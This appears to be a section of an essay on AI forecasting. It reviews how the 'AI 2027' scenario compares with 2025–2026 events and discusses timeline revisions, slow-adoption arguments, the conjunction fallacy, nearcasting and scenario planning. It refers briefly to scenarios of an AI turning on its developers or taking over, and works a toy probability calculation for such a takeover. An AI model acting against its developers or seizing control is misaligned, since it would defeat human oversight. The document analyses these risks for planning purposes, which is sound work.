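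AI 2027 later added a note that 2027 had been its authors' most likely year at the time of publication, and that their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year can still be improbable. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less has 2027 as their most likely year, but thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be some other year. Readers who took the title as a firm prediction misunderstood it, though the title made this an easy mistake.

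### How AI 2027 has held up

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's first nine months with what happened. For each numerical prediction, it estimated how fast events were moving relative to the scenario. Averaging across categories gave an overall pace of about 65% of the scenario's. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, but seven of them are about computing power. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) added a note to the post saying that the pace was about 75% based on newer data.

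The scenario predicted that by mid-2025 AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario put its leading company three to nine months ahead, while the authors put the real lead at zero to two months. They also found they had published an incorrect graph of time horizons. Real progress was 66% as fast as that graph showed, but 104% as fast as their model actually implied.

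Most of the predictions about events were also correct, including that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable. Some were easy to make, and the authors admit that one described something already true when they published. The contentious parts of the scenario, such as an AI that turns on its developers, come later, so accurate predictions for 2025 are much stronger evidence for the authors' view of how fast AI is progressing than for either ending.

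They have also revised their dates several times:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, in the scenario | AI automates coding | Early 2027 |
| Around the start of 2026, by Kokotajlo | AI automates coding | Late 2029 |
| April 2026, by Kokotajlo | AI automates coding | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026, by Kokotajlo | AI replaces human AI researchers | Even odds before 2029 |
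| November 2026, by all the forecasters | AI replaces human AI researchers | Probably during 2027 |

Here, AI counts as having automated coding when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The researcher milestone is similar but harder to reach, so the change in November is larger than it appears from the dates alone.

Some of the earlier revision was a matter of judgement. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the time horizon needed for automated coding from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. With horizons doubling every four months, this change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it isn't clear which horizon would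 be enough, or whether any would.

The November revision came mainly from a different kind of evidence, METR's study of Anthropic from the inside. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, the chance of this had been less than 4% under even their most aggressive model.

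They responded much as a direct judge would. They now thought AI would probably replace human AI researchers in 2027 and that companies weren't on track to make such a system safe, so they called for an industry-wide pause or a substantial slowdown. (The same group had proposed the monthly limit on risk.)

An observation that had a 4% chance under a model is a reason to doubt the model, but also to check the observation. Outsiders can't do much to check this one. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. If the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range, the observation is much less surprising. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted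 METR's central estimate and thought a simple extrapolation put fully self-improving AI less than a year away, but allowed that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could appear.

The sharpest criticism comes from Naam (2026), whose *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared the forecasts with OpenAI and Google data on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths in *AI 2027* were over 100 times those at either company. Extending METR's results to September 2026 gave 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam also found that the gap was growing.

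Real research tasks are vaguer than METR's, so AI's time horizons on them should be shorter, but a gap this large makes it hard to believe that AI will soon be doing year-long projects alone. The gap is weaker evidence against the idea that AI speeds up research, because a system that can be trusted only with short jobs could still save a lot of time if researchers gave it thousands of them.

### The case for slow adoption

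In the same month as *AI 2027*, Narayanan and Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology", in which they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products. Fast progress in the first doesn't guarantee fast progress in the others. Factories, for example, took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation and caution to slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They also expect people to stay in control, with more and more jobs consisting of supervising AI.

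The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. In a joint article later in 2025, they agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a system that could do nearly everything people can, and that such a system would not be normal if it came soon. They still disagreed about how likely it was to come soon.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The time horizons METR measures have grown very fast, and Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation. But *AI 2027*'s timeline model implied a horizon of about three working weeks at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026. In November, METR measured 27 hours, less than a quarter of that, even at the easier 50% success rate.

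Models also did badly on tasks where quality is hard to check. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that they fell short on open-ended tasks.

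Programmers have adopted AI quickly. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, was earning over $500 million a year by September 2025 and over $2.5 billion a few months later. But programmers are unusually well placed to adopt AI, since they can test its work immediately and don't need a regulator's permission. Heavy use also doesn't prove that the tools help. In a randomised trial of tools from early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took longer with AI, though the tools have improved a great deal since.

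An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends, without waiting for hospitals or banks to reorganise. If AI then makes AI research much faster, capabilities could advance quickly while most of the economy is still adopting last year's products. Slow adoption elsewhere is therefore weak evidence against *AI 2027*. Stronger evidence would be a finding that AI companies gain little from their own models, because experiments still take time or because people still have to choose which ones to run. METR's estimate for Anthropic is evidence that the gains there are not so small, as far as outsiders can tell.

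### Why a detailed story convinces too easily

Each detail added to a scenario makes the whole less likely, just as each extra step lowered Carlsmith's overall probability. If a scenario contains thirty developments, each 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all of them happen is about 4%.

Readers tend to find a scenario more likely when it has more detail, though added detail can't make it more likely. Forecasters made this mistake when they rated a diplomatic break as more likely if it came with an invasion of Poland. Psychologists call it the *conjunction fallacy*. In their best-known experiment on it, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared about social justice as a student. About 85% of people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

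*AI 2027* is vulnerable to this. Its committee, spies and numbered AI agents make the story vivid without making an AI takeover more probable. A reader who finishes it more worried should ask how much of the worry comes from new evidence and how much from good storytelling. The same applies to an optimistic story about careful adoption.

AI could kill everyone by a route other than the one in the story, so the low probability of that exact story is a poor reason to dismiss its conclusion.

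AI 2027 compares its exercise to the American military's war games about Taiwan. It argues that working through the whole sequence makes people notice questions they would otherwise miss, and sometimes changes how likely they think an outcome is. Somebody who gives AI takeover a 20% chance doesn't have to say who would discover the problem, whether they could switch the system off, or what the government would know by then. A scenario writer has to answer such questions, and critics can then challenge the answers. Concrete predictions can also be checked sooner. In February 2026 it was possible to compare the scenario's first nine months with what had happened, whereas a bare probability of catastrophe by 2100 could hardly have been tested by then.

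This is a good argument for writing scenarios, but not for relying on just one. A writer who works through a single scenario in detail will notice the gaps in it but may miss a different scenario entirely. *AI 2027* added a second ending, which helped, but both endings follow the same two years of events.

### Planning before the date is known

Nearcasting, which Karnofsky proposed in 2022, avoids some of the trouble because it doesn't require predicting when anything will happen. The planner supposes that transformative AI is about to arrive in a world otherwise much like today's, with current companies, governments and training methods. They then ask what problems the people in charge would face, what those people should do, and what advance preparation would have helped them. Karnofsky worked through the example of an imaginary company, Magma, which expects to be able to build transformative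 AI very soon and has to decide how to make it safe.

Nearcasting keeps planners from depending on inventions nobody has made yet, and they can repeat it as the world changes. It doesn't estimate the chance that transformative AI will arrive soon. If it arrives in 20 years, the companies and the technology may be so different that much of the plan is useless. The November forecasts make nearcasting look more relevant, since someone who expects automated AI research in 2027 is already planning for a world much like today's.

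RAND's review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also advises planners to worry less about when *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) will arrive. AGI here means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models drafted most of the review under the direction of researchers, who checked and revised the text. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. They give this shared direction some weight, but consider the methods immature. Rewording a survey question can move the forecast by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition of AGI stays the same.

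Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to organise scenarios. Defence planners, for example, prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They pick scenarios that are plausible, would matter a great deal and lack adequate preparation. This differs from acting on the most likely outcome, because choosing scenarios partly by their consequences brings the stakes back into the decision, though without quantifying them. Sarma and colleagues also warn against planning around futures that seem comfortable and probable.

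They still think probabilities are useful if forecasters show how a choice would change them. Yudkowsky found this missing from p(doom). Jackson and colleagues find a related weakness in scenarios, which are hard to rank because there are few good ways to assign them probabilities. One remedy they discuss is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of causes in which each step's probability depends on the earlier steps.

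Here is a small example with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI automates AI research in 2027. If it does, companies have a 30% chance of slowing down. The chance of an AI takeover is 10% if they slow down and 40% if they don't. The chance of a takeover by this route is then

0.6 × (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 18.6%.

A treaty that doubled the chance of slowing down would reduce this to 13.2%. The scenario shows which decision matters, and the probabilities, though still guesses, give a rough idea of how much changing it would help.

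Sarma and colleagues also want governments to decide in advance which observations would make them abandon the assumption that they have plenty of time. One of their examples is AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own. That hasn't happened yet, since METR's 27-hour horizon is about three and a half working days. At the current pace, though, a two-week horizon is less than six months away. Another example is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Only AI companies can measure that well, and they have commercial reasons not to share the results.
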